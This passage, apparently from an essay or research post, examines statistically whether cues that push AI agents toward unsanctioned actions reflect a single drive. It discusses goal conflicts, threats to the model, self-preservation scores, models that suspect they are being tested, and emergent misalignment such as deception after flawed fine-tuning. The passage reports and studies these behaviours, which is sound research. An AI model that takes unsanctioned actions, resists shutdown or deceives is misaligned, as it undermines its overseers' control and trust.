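The date and the name of a tag are clearly cues in the sense used here, but not all of the others are. Whether an action would work is part of what the option offers, just as pay is part of what the courier's jobs offer. Human review also changes what is likely to follow from an action.

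For each sample, the team chose the value of every factor at random and independently of the others. A threat was therefore equally likely with or without a goal conflict, so the analysis could separate their effects. This independence is weaker than the kind defined above, because factors that vary separately can still resemble each other. For example, goal conflicts and threats both came as long, explicit documents about company plans, and both might affect a model partly by making the scenario more dramatic.

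### Measuring shifts in log-odds

Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effects by fitting the equation

$$P(\text{unsanctioned}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-c_1(F_1)-\dots-c_{12}(F_{12})\right)}$$

Here *b* sets the base rate for a particular model and environment, and *c*₁(*F*₁) is the contribution of the first factor at its current value. The equation is simpler in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's probability to that of its alternative. The log-odds of the unsanctioned action are *b* plus the 12 contributions.

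Suppose a model acts badly 10% of the time, and a goal conflict and an instruction to act independently each double the odds. The odds start at 1 to 9. With both factors present, they are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. This calculation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whether or not other factors are present.

Log-odds also put rare and common behaviours on one scale. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a much bigger change in the model's behaviour. Rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% each roughly double the odds.

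Most effects in this study are shifts rather than reversals. Claude Opus 4.5 took no unsanctioned actions in nine of the 11 environments, and doubling the odds of a 1% behaviour leaves it very rare. But a shift contains more information than a reversal, because a reversal happens only if the agent was already close to indifferent, and so depends partly on where the agent started.

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the AI a goal, making that goal conflict with the humans' goals, telling it to avoid actions humans would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. The team also fitted the equation separately to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. When goals and goal conflicts had a significant effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats and whether the reasoning was private had less consistent effects. Human review and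 whether the action would work had even less consistent effects, and these were less often large.

Goal conflict is therefore the strongest candidate for a real cue with a stable direction, but its largest effects have a fairly mundane explanation. In the chip-purchase scenario, the Claude 4.5 models almost never disobeyed without a goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Järviniemi and colleagues think this might be a reasonable response to a tense situation rather than a sign of bad motives.

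The factors that should have mattered little mostly had small effects. Changing the name of the reasoning tag had very small effects, but one of the few that were clearly not zero came from a tag that had often appeared in published tests of AI alignment. The most capable models may have learned to associate it with being tested. Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. So experimenters can't assume that a change without obvious meaning has no effect, and it makes sense to include such changes as controls.

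### Strategic and non-strategic weight

To compare the two groups of factors, the team fitted the equation with no factors, with only the strategic ones, with only the non-strategic ones, and with all 12. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the improvements in log-likelihood (a measure of fit) that the last three bring over the first. The strategic share is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{C}+\frac{C-B}{C}\right)$$

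The first term is how much the strategic factors explain alone, and the second is how much they add once the other factors are included. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the share is 55%.

The actual share was slightly over half on average, and for most of the 17 models with enough data it lay between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. If a single drive for self-preservation were behind most unsanctioned behaviour, we might expect strategic factors, and threats in particular, to dominate, but they didn't. This is weak evidence, because the share depends on which 12 factors the team chose and how strongly it worded them. Adding a blunter instruction could change the share a lot, for example, even though adding six more irrelevant dates would not. Järviniemi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether half is high or low.

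### Circular analysis

Unsanctioned behaviour is rare. The first versions of the environments typically produced none, so the team had to modify them until some appeared. The team's most useful warning is that researchers who do this and then test what caused the behaviour risk *circular analysis*, in which the way they selected a setting produces the result they later find.

If researchers tune a scenario until a model misbehaves, almost any further change will reduce the misbehaviour. Suppose they put a threat to the AI in a scenario and rewrite the rest until the model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves less after they delete the threat, that alone doesn't show that the threat had aroused a drive for self-preservation.

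To illustrate how large this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose a model misbehaves 1.8% of the time in a typical version of a scenario, which is a log-odds of −4. Each wording shifts the log-odds by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If researchers try 50 wordings and keep the one that produces the most misbehaviour, its shift will be about 2.25 on average, and the model will misbehave about 15% of the time. If deleting the threat replaces this shift with a typical one, the rate falls back to around 1.8%. The odds drop by a factor of more than nine even though the threat had no effect. In practice, most of the text would stay the same, so some of the shift would remain and the drop would be smaller.

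Running the chosen version again wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the quirk is a real property of that wording. The problem gets worse with many cues. Deleting the threat, changing the date and renaming the chief executive would all tend to reduce the behaviour. Someone who saw only the results would find many different changes having the same effect, which is the pattern that is supposed to indicate a single drive.

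Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each modification on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and keeping changes that raised the average rate. This meant the tuning didn't favour any particular combination. A matched control would also help. If replacing the threat with an equally long passage about the office car park reduces misbehaviour just as much, the threat's content doesn't explain the reduction. The "other" setting for threats comes close to such a control, since it sometimes uses a threat to a different AI, but it isn't a clean one because it also includes milder threats to the same AI.

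These precautions make the comparison between factors more trustworthy, but the environments are still not typical. The team selected them to produce unsanctioned behaviour, and some models wrote that they thought they were being tested.

### Context against trivial changes

Trhlik and colleagues didn't need to search for rare behaviour, because a model asked to choose between two countries will nearly always choose one. Their comparison with paraphrasing and temperature is also the most direct test of whether changing the setting affects a model's choices more than noise does. They asked six questions about every pair of 15 countries, 20 times in each order in each of five settings, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model.

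For each question, they tested whether a model chose differently in two settings across the 105 pairs of countries. They counted only choices that stayed the same when the options were reordered. The share of significant tests ranged from 25% for the smallest Llama to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was 37% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Context probably matters more than paraphrasing here, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The 10% rate for paraphrases in Llama-3.3-70B comes from only 30 tests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A count of significant tests also doesn't measure effect size, since collecting more answers would make more tests significant.

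In the second experiment, the five models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives in different regions, receiving money or stopping the model's own shutdown. The broad order hardly changed with the setting, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. The reversals were mostly between outcomes in the same domain, which the models presumably valued so similarly that a small effect of the setting could reverse their order.

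Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap would appear even if the settings had no effect, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. The rates in two settings differed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

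So these shifts look real, but the settings are not independent cues. Asking for a vlog script instead of a news article changes the formality, the audience and the point of view at once. Any of these might cause the shift, and two settings might have similar effects because they share one. To separate them, an experimenter could ask for a formal vlog, or for a news article in the first person.

The choice of baseline matters too. Compared with their average across the settings, all five models leaned further towards countries in the Global South when writing a vlog script and further towards the Global North when they had no stated task. The version with no task, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, was therefore near one end of the range. With that version as the baseline, adding a task will tend to shift choices towards the South, whatever the task is. With a baseline in the middle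 of the range, some of the same tasks would shift choices north and others south.

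## What it takes for reversals to share one axis

A different baseline can change the apparent direction of a cue's effect, but it can't create or remove a common axis. An observer looking for one needs to know how far each cue shifts each of several behaviours, not just which choices it reverses.

### The effect matrix

An *effect matrix* is a table with one row per cue and one column per behaviour. Each cell gives the log-odds of the behaviour with the cue minus its log-odds without it. Suppose the courier's cues all work by changing one *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that explains why several observed ones vary together. Here it is the appetite for big wins. Each cue has a strength *s*, which is how much it changes the appetite, and each behaviour has a sensitivity *b*, which is how far one unit of appetite shifts its log-odds. If the appetite acts linearly, so that doubling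 the change in appetite doubles every shift, then the cell for cue *i* and behaviour *j* is

$$E_{ij} = s_i b_j$$

Suppose the clock has a strength of 1.0 and the music 0.5. The dispatcher also pinned up a photograph of the courier's children, which has a strength of −0.8 because it reduces the appetite. The behaviours are taking the risky job (sensitivity 2.0), betting on football (1.0) and checking the bicycle's brakes before setting off (−0.5). The last sensitivity is negative because an eager courier skips the check.

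| Cue | Risky job | Football bet | Brake check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Music | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Photograph | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row. A convenient way to check this is to take any two rows and any two columns, multiply the cells at opposite corners, and subtract one product from the other. The result is a *tetrad difference*, and with a single linear variable it is always zero:

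$$E_{ij}E_{kl} - E_{il}E_{kj} = s_i b_j s_k b_l - s_i b_l s_k b_j = 0$$

The tetrad difference for the clock and the music, with jobs and bets, is 2.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 1.0 = 0. For the clock and the photograph, with bets and brake checks, it is 1.0 × 0.4 − (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0. The table has nine tetrad differences, but if four well-chosen ones are zero, the other five must be zero too. Four is also the value of (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) for three cues and three behaviours, which was the saving in Miller's count.

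If the observer had used the clock as the baseline, the music row would become −1.0, −0.5 and 0.25, so the music would seem to make the courier cautious. But that row would still be a multiple of the others, and the tetrad differences would still be zero.

Each cell is an estimate, so tetrad differences in real data are never exactly zero. If each cell has a standard error of 0.1, the tetrad difference for the clock and the music, with jobs and bets, has a standard error of about 0.25. A difference of 0.2 there would be no reason to reject a single variable. Weak cues also pass this test too easily. A cue with no effect has a row of zeros, so every tetrad difference involving it is zero whatever the other cues do.

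### Why counting reversals misleads

Suppose that without any cue the log-odds of a football bet are −0.6, which is a probability of 35%. The clock and the music both work through the same appetite, but the music's effect is half as strong. The clock adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 60%, so the preference reverses. The music adds 0.5, which raises it only to 48%, so the preference doesn't reverse. Someone who counted reversals would wrongly conclude that the clock affects betting and the music doesn't, and might look for a mechanism specific to clocks.

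The whole table can mislead in this way. If the risky job also starts at −0.6, and the brake check at 0.3, or 57%, the clock reverses all three behaviours, the music reverses only the choice of job, and the photograph reverses nothing. But the photograph is a stronger cue than the music, and it cuts the chance of the risky job from 35% to 10%. It causes no reversals because the courier already favoured the cautious option in all three behaviours.

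Reversals of one choice from one baseline must therefore all go in the same direction. A courier who starts out preferring the safe job can only reverse towards risk. The original observation was that the clock, the music and the nickname all reversed the choice of job in the same direction, but any three reversals of that choice would have done so. An observer who records shifts in preference would also notice the cues that made the courier more cautious.

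### Factor analysis

The standard tool for finding latent variables is *factor analysis*, a family of statistical methods that explain correlations among many measures by a few latent variables. Charles Spearman developed it in 1904 to study intelligence. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

$$X_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where η is the latent variable, or factor, λ is the test's *loading* on it, and ε is an error specific to the test. If η has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the covariance between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Covariances therefore have the same product form as the cells of the effect matrix, and their tetrad differences vanish for the same reason.

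We can apply this to the courier by treating each cue as a person and each behaviour as a test. In the table above, every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, so one factor explains all the variation, with loadings in the ratio 2.0 to 1.0 to −0.5.

Three cues are far too few for factor analysis in practice, because two columns of three random numbers will have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 about 29% of the time. Factor analysis also uses only the variation around each column's average. If the clock, the music and the nickname all raised the appetite equally, each column would contain the same number three times, and there would be no correlations to explain, even though one appetite had caused every shift. Including the no-cue condition as a row of zeros fixes this second problem.

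A factor model can fit a set of measures very well even if the supposed factor has no effects of its own, so a good fit does not show that the factor is a cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) make this point in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*. The stronger claim is that everything that affects the measures, or depends on them, does so through the factor. They prove that this claim can be tested, because if a treatment acts only through the factor, its effect on each measure, divided by that measure's loading, must be the same for all the measures. This is the product rule with the treatment in place of a cue.

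VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a set of five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Earlier factor analyses had suggested that one factor accounts for much of the variation in the answers. In a study of nearly 13,000 Americans, people who scored high on four of the statements were 15% to 28% less likely than low scorers to die within four years. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was only 2%. The test strongly rejected the product rule (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹¹), a problem the earlier factor analyses had not revealed. With that many people, the test can detect small departures from the rule, so one factor might still be a decent approximation for some purposes, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do not think the scale is a bad one.

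They also devised a version of the test that needs no loadings, only two measures and three conditions. Two behaviours, each measured with the clock, with the music and with no cue, would be enough, so the test suits an effect matrix well.

### When the effects are not linear

The product rule assumes that each extra unit of appetite adds the same shift, which is often false. Suppose the courier's interest in risky jobs levels off, so that the clock shifts it by 1.6 and the music by 1.5, while they still shift betting by 1.0 and 0.5. The tetrad difference is then 1.6 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 1.5 = −0.7. An observer who trusted the product rule would wrongly reject a single variable.

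*State-trace analysis*, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, requires much less. The observer plots one behaviour against another, with one point for each condition. If a single variable controls both behaviours, and each only rises or only falls as that variable increases, all the points must lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, which applies the method to sentence ratings, explains that the points don't have to lie on such a curve when several processes are at work, and probably won't.

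In the example where risky jobs level off, the clock has a larger effect than the music on both behaviours, so the points can lie on one rising curve. If the clock had the larger effect on jobs but the music had the larger effect on bets, no rising curve could pass through both points. The results of Verplanck and Hayes's experiment failed a test of this kind, because food-deprived rats drank less than undeprived rats in one condition and more in another.

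A cue that changes one behaviour and leaves another alone doesn't always show that the two depend on different variables. It does under the linear model, as long as both behaviours are supposed to respond to the variable. But the courier might only start betting once the appetite passes some threshold. The music could then increase risky jobs without affecting bets, even if a single appetite drives both. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that dissociations like this are neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring several variables, and that many published ones disappear under state-trace analysis.

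State-trace analysis is a weaker test because it makes weaker assumptions. Two unrelated behaviours will rank three cues in the same order, or in exactly opposite orders, one time in three by chance. With five cues this happens one time in 60, so the analysis needs a good number of cues with clearly different strengths.

A failed test also has more than one explanation. According to *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, a plot that bends back on itself could mean either that there are two variables or that the assumption of steady change was wrong. For example, moderate excitement might make the courier bet more, while extreme excitement leaves no time for betting.

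A failed test does not show that there are two separate systems. *State-trace analysis*, a paper on connectionist networks, simulated a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that processes sequences. Changing its learning rate produced plots with more than one curve, though there was only one network. So it is better to think of the method as counting the quantities that vary than as counting the mechanisms they belong to. That suits the argument about drives fairly well, since a drive is supposed to be a quantity that varies.

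### One axis without one cause

Passing these tests doesn't establish a single cause either, because at least four other arrangements can produce the same result. Each requires a different check.

The most important case for the courier is a pair of variables that every chosen cue happens to change together. Suppose the courier has an appetite for big wins and a separate feeling of being in a hurry. Each unit of appetite adds 1.5 to the log-odds of taking the risky job and 1.0 to the log-odds of betting, and has no effect on brake checks. Each unit of hurry adds 1.0 to the log-odds of taking the risky job, subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of checking the brakes, and has no effect on betting. The clock raises appetite by 1.0 and hurry by 0.5, the music raises them by 0.5 and 0.25, and the photograph lowers them by 0.8 and 0.4.

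These numbers reproduce all nine cells of the effect matrix above exactly. For example, the clock and the risky job give 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. All the tetrad differences are zero and one factor fits perfectly, even though two variables produce the effects. More data on the same cues would never reveal that there are two.

A cue that separates the two candidates, hurry and appetite, would reveal it. Suppose a dispatcher's impatient foot-tapping raises hurry by 1.0 and leaves appetite unchanged. This adds a row of 1.0 for risky jobs, 0 for bets and −1.0 for brake checks. The tetrad difference for the clock and the foot-tapping, across jobs and bets, is now 2.0 × 0 − 1.0 × 1.0 = −1.0. The state-trace test also fails, because the foot-tapping discourages brake checks more than the clock does but encourages risky jobs less.

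*Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, makes the general point that several variables that always change together act like one "virtual" variable and will give a single curve however the researcher sorts the data. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses cues because they all seem exciting, or all seem threatening, because such cues are likely to resemble each other in several ways. A researcher who suspects a drive should instead identify the best rival variable and look for cues that ought to change only one of the two, even if these cues seem unlikely to cause reversals.

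#### Many small components

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, thought that a general factor could arise from many small, independent components, which he called bonds. Each mental test draws on some of them. Two tests that share bonds have correlated scores, and a test that draws on more bonds shares more with every other test. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, credit Thomson with seeing as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's factor.

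The same idea works for cues. Suppose the courier has 100 unrelated habits, and the clock triggers a random 40 of them and the music a random 20. The choice of job depends on a random 50, and betting on a random 25. On average, 20 of the habits that the clock triggers affect the choice of job (40 × 50 / 100) and 10 affect betting. For the music, the numbers are 10 and 5. If each of these habits adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the shifts are 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the same as in the table. Here, a cue's "strength" is just the share of habits it triggers, and a behaviour's "sensitivity" is the share it depends on.

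These are averages, so the real overlaps would vary a little by chance. The number of habits shared by the clock and the choice of job would typically be within two or three of 20. With 10,000 habits in the same proportions, the typical deviation would be about 1%. So the more fragmented the courier's motives are, the more they can look like a single drive, provided the fragments mostly push the same way and the overlaps are close to random.

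Researchers still disagree about how seriously to take Thomson's model. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two models imply very different things about the brain. Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson offered his model only as an illustration, not as a description of how the mind physically works, and that it in effect restates Spearman's ideas.

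If ordinary test scores can't distinguish the models, we need other evidence to choose between them. Critics of Thomson observed that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, which is odd if a high loading means that a test draws on many bonds. They also observed that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the impairment should be general if bonds are widely shared. An observer of the courier could make similar checks. If a very simple behaviour, such as pressing a button to enter a lottery, responded more strongly to the cues than complicated behaviours did, that would be evidence against a large collection of habits. Precise measurement would also help, because the uneven overlaps should produce small but repeatable departures from the product rule, while a single linear variable should produce none.

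#### Behaviours that reinforce each other

A common axis can also arise if the behaviours affect one another. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) uses lakes as an analogy. Lakes with clean water might also have more species and recover faster from disturbance, so that one factor summarises how healthy a lake is. That factor needn't reflect a single inner quality, because these traits can vary together when the parts of an ecosystem support one another.

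Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 mental processes that grow and then level off. Each process has its own limit, *K*, and the simulation draws these limits independently, so a person with a high limit for memory is no more likely to have a high limit for language. But every process helps the others to grow. In their equations, growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + 0.05 \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

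which means that each process ends up at its own limit plus 5% of the total of the other 15. This small boost adds up, and an average process levels off at about four times its own limit. The final levels have correlations of about 0.5 with each other, and a model with one factor fits them well. The simulation contains no general factor. Without the mutual help, the correlations are close to zero.

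The courier version needs only two behaviours. Suppose the clock directly affects only the choice of job, by 0.2, and the music directly affects only betting, also by 0.2. But a big payout encourages betting and a winning bet encourages risky jobs, so each behaviour passes on 90% of its shift to the other. Once the behaviours settle, the clock has shifted jobs by 1.05 and bets by 0.95, while the music has shifted bets by 1.05 and jobs by 0.95. All four shifts are close to 1. If each has a standard error of 0.1, the tetrad difference of 0.21 is only about as large as its standard error, so an observer would probably miss it.

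To detect this, the observer could stop one of the behaviours. If the courier can't bet, the clock's effect on jobs should fall from 1.05 to 0.2, and the music should have no effect on jobs. If a single appetite were responsible, neither effect would change. Asking a language model each question in a fresh session does something similar, although behaviours could still have reinforced each other during training.

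Researchers studying human abilities have mostly looked for reinforcement over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and vice versa. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. These results fit mutual reinforcement better than a single general ability, but good schooling might produce a similar pattern, and neither study manipulated either skill.

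#### One judge

The common axis might come from the rater rather than the agent. Suppose the dispatcher rates the courier's boldness in choosing jobs, riding and talking to customers. The dispatcher believes that clocks make people reckless, so he or she adds two points to every rating when the clock is running. The dispatcher also adds one point to every rating when music is playing. The effect matrix then has a row of twos and a row of ones, and every tetrad difference is zero, even if the courier behaves the same way every day.

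Researchers who have one language model grade all of another model's answers run the same risk. To test for this, they can hide the cue from the judge, use a different judge for each behaviour, or measure behaviour that needs no judge, such as which option the graded model picked. If the axis then disappears, it came from the judge.

### Differences between agents and changes within one

Most factor analysis in psychology compares people with each other, usually on a single occasion. Such a factor need not correspond to anything that varies within any one person. For example, couriers who ride fast may crash less often than slow ones because they tend to be better riders, yet each courier may crash more on days when they ride faster than usual. Speed and crashes would then be negatively correlated across couriers but positively correlated within each courier.

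Peter Molenaar made this argument in general form in 2004, using theorems about when an average across many systems matches an average over time in one of them. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates the argument that results about differences between people carry over to changes within a person only under two conditions. The process must be stable over time, with constant averages and no trends or cycles, and every person must follow the same model, with the same number of factors and the same loadings. Learning and development violate the first condition almost by definition, so Molenaar thinks the conditions rarely hold in psychology.

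Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), consider the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers on an intelligence test. The usual factor model explains why Einstein scored higher than someone else, but not how he arrived at any answer. Two people with the same score might have used quite different methods. The paper also describes simulations in which each person had a different factor structure, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the population very well.

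They contrast this with height, which works the same way within and between people. Einstein in platform shoes, for example, could reach the same shelf as a taller man. They suggest that moods and arousal may also work this way, while a stable trait might differ between people without ever varying within one person. A drive, in the sense used here, has to be like height, because a cue is supposed to raise or lower it in a particular agent.

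Weinberger (2015) objected to the idea that a latent variable can cause only differences between people, arguing that if it is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this argument makes clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are. The dispute matters little for the courier, since both sides would want to see the variable change within one person before concluding that it caused that person's behaviour.

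Test scores can share a strong general factor across people but a much weaker one across a single person's days. For *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults take nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each. They measured how evenly the nine tests loaded on the strongest factor, with a maximum of 3. Comparing people with each other gave 2.93, which is close to a perfect general factor. Comparing each person's days gave 2.08, and removing long-term trends such as improvement with practice reduced this to 1.06. With those trends removed, the correlations between people predicted someone's good and bad days no better than guessing that person's average, for nearly all the tests.

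Experiments can have this problem even though they manipulate the cues. Suppose half of all couriers respond to excitement only by taking risky jobs, and the other half only by betting. The clock shifts the affected behaviour by 2.0, and the music shifts it by 1.0. Averaged over all couriers, the clock shifts both jobs and bets by 1.0, and the music shifts both by 0.5. The tetrad difference is zero and the two behaviours seem to rise together, but they don't in any individual courier. The experiments on the mating motive compared groups of students, so they couldn't have ruled this out even if their results had replicated.

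The remedy is to build a separate effect matrix for each agent. With people this takes months of testing, during which they learn and get bored. A language model with fixed weights can answer the same questions thousands of times in fresh sessions, so it comes much closer than any person to being stable over time. But Molenaar's other condition still matters when researchers compare many models. If models that flatter users also tend to take more risks, the cause might be a difference in how their developers trained them, and there may be no cue that can change both behaviours together in any one of those models.

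## Factor analyses of language-model behaviour

Most published factor analyses of language models compare many models, so their factors describe how models differ. The argument about drives requires an effect matrix for a single model, covering many cues and behaviours. A few recent studies come closer to providing one. The comparisons between models are still worth examining, partly because people could easily mistake them for evidence of a drive.

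### A general factor of alignment

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, flattery, protecting privacy and seeking power. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, then mentions having raised $2 million before. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 for ideal behaviour.

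Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. Petrova and Burden also ran a principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of the behaviours that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That component captured 60.2% of the variation, and the second captured 7.8%.

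With more behaviours than models, chance alone can produce a large component. Parallel analysis allows for this by running the same calculation on many tables of random numbers of the same size. The first component in the real data captured as much variation as 22.28 of the 37 behaviours would if they were unrelated, compared with a threshold of 5.34 that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. No other component passed, so Petrova and Burden settled on one factor, which they compare to general intelligence.

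Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the comparison with random tables assumes that the 24 models are independent, and four of them are Qwen3 models from the same company. Petrova and Burden also report an internal consistency of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. This adds little evidence, because with 37 behaviours an average correlation of only 0.2 would give 0.90.

Among the 19 models with a score on a general index of capability, that score correlated with the factor at 0.72, so capability explains about half of the factor's variation. If the same holds for all 24 models, the other half covers about 29% of the total variation in behaviour (0.48 × 60.2%), far more than the second component does. So something besides capability probably links these behaviours. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the link might just come from developers applying similar training to all of the behaviours,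 which would not require a shared state inside a model.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with better general alignment show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring seems to imply the opposite. Their example gives a 5 to a model that supports a switch that can shut it down at any time. On that scoring, a negative loading means that better-aligned models were slightly less likely to support the switch.

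I wouldn't read much into either version, because with 24 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Avoiding bias towards the model's own continuation is a separate behaviour that sounds much the same, but its loading was 0.496. If there is a drive for self-preservation, these two measures of it give different results, as Hinde complained that measures of thirst do.

Petrova and Burden checked their single judge against human raters and two other models. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the human raters' scores on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's on about 450. All three model judges rated Claude models higher by similar amounts, so simple favouritism looks unlikely. However, the judge and the humans rarely picked out the same faults in a conversation. They may all have been reacting partly to a general impression of the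 answer, which would raise the correlations between behaviours.

Even a real factor can be hard to name. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects from empathy to well-being. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. Emotionality is one possible name for it, because it correlated strongly with questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions.

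Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. When they told the models to answer as a typical human would, the models disagreed less about some questions. A score built from those questions correlated at 0.86 with the component. A tendency to give socially desirable answers was also related to the component, but in the opposite direction. Six properties of the questions, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the questions related to the component, so this description of it is incomplete. The label "alignment" might similarly cover some habit of answering, such as caution.

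### Training sets in place of cues

Studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow flawed task starts to misbehave more broadly, come closer to an effect matrix because they measure changes in behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for this, EMERGE, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained each of eight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong medical advice and flattering answers. They measured how much the 104 resulting models had changed in eight behaviours: deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, abuse, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content and help with weapons of mass destruction.

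If a model shows a behaviour at a rate of *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, they define the shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 40% is thus a shift of 0.25, or a quarter of the possible increase. Domingues and colleagues left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They also trained comparison models on good answers, mostly to the same prompts. The average shift was 0.233 after training on flawed answers and −0.023 after training on good ones, so most of the change came from the content of the answers.

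Each of the eight models has its own table of 13 training sets by eight behaviours, with some cells missing. Training changes the model itself, so it is not a cue, but the product rule applies to these tables in the same way.

Domingues and colleagues went on to estimate how many dimensions the shifts effectively have. If component *k* captures a share *p* of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

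$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Effective dimensionality equals 1 if a single component captures everything and 8 if eight components capture equal shares. The three largest shares were 77.5%, 9.8% and 4.1%, and the effective dimensionality was 1.63. Shuffling the behaviour labels, which destroys any relationship between the behaviours, gave an average of 7.38, with 95% of shuffles between 7.04 and 7.67.

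The eight behaviours are clearly far from independent, but an effective dimensionality of 1.63 is not enough to conclude that one variable explains them. If six of the behaviours always moved together, and the other two moved together but independently of the six, there would be two separate variables, yet the effective dimensionality would be 1.6, which is 1 / (0.75² + 0.25²). The real shifts don't follow this pattern, because all eight behaviours contribute positively to the largest component, but you can only find that out by looking at the contributions themselves.

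A bigger problem for our purposes is that this figure mostly reflects differences between models. To remove differences between datasets, Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each training set's average profile across the eight models. The argument about drives depends on the differences this removed. The remaining variation is mostly in how much more or less one model shifted than the others after the same training.

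Some models respond to this kind of training more than others. Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001, perhaps because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. A model that barely changes has a shift near zero for every behaviour, and this alone makes the behaviours look related.

The published averages for each model give a rough idea of how much this matters. The shifts in deception and discrimination correlate at 0.65 across all eight models, but at only 0.19 without the two extremes, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B. Dropping extremes tends to weaken any correlation, and six models are very few. Still, the correlation between hallucination and discrimination only falls from 0.99 to 0.97 when the same two models are dropped, so deception seems to be an exception. Deception also dominates the second component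 in Domingues and colleagues' analysis.

Their main finding is that models with the same misalignment score can still differ considerably in individual behaviours. Earlier studies mostly summarise emergent misalignment as the share of bad answers to a small set of questions, often the same eight. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of trained models that had identical rates on those eight. Within a pair, the average shift across behaviours typically differed by only 0.041, but the largest difference on any single behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what measurement noise would produce.

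This is compatible with an effective dimensionality of 1.63, because a large shared component can coexist with sizeable differences in detail. The pairwise comparison also includes the differences between training sets that the other analysis removed.

If a single linear variable explained the shifts, every training set should shift a given model's behaviours in the same proportions, so the same behaviour should always shift most. Averaged over the models, deception shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets, and something else did for the other four. I'd count this as weak evidence against a single variable, because averaging over models could have changed the order, and deception starts from a rate of 40% to 70%, so it may respond differently from behaviours that start near zero. Testing the product rule separately in each model's table would be much more informative.

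### Working styles of agents

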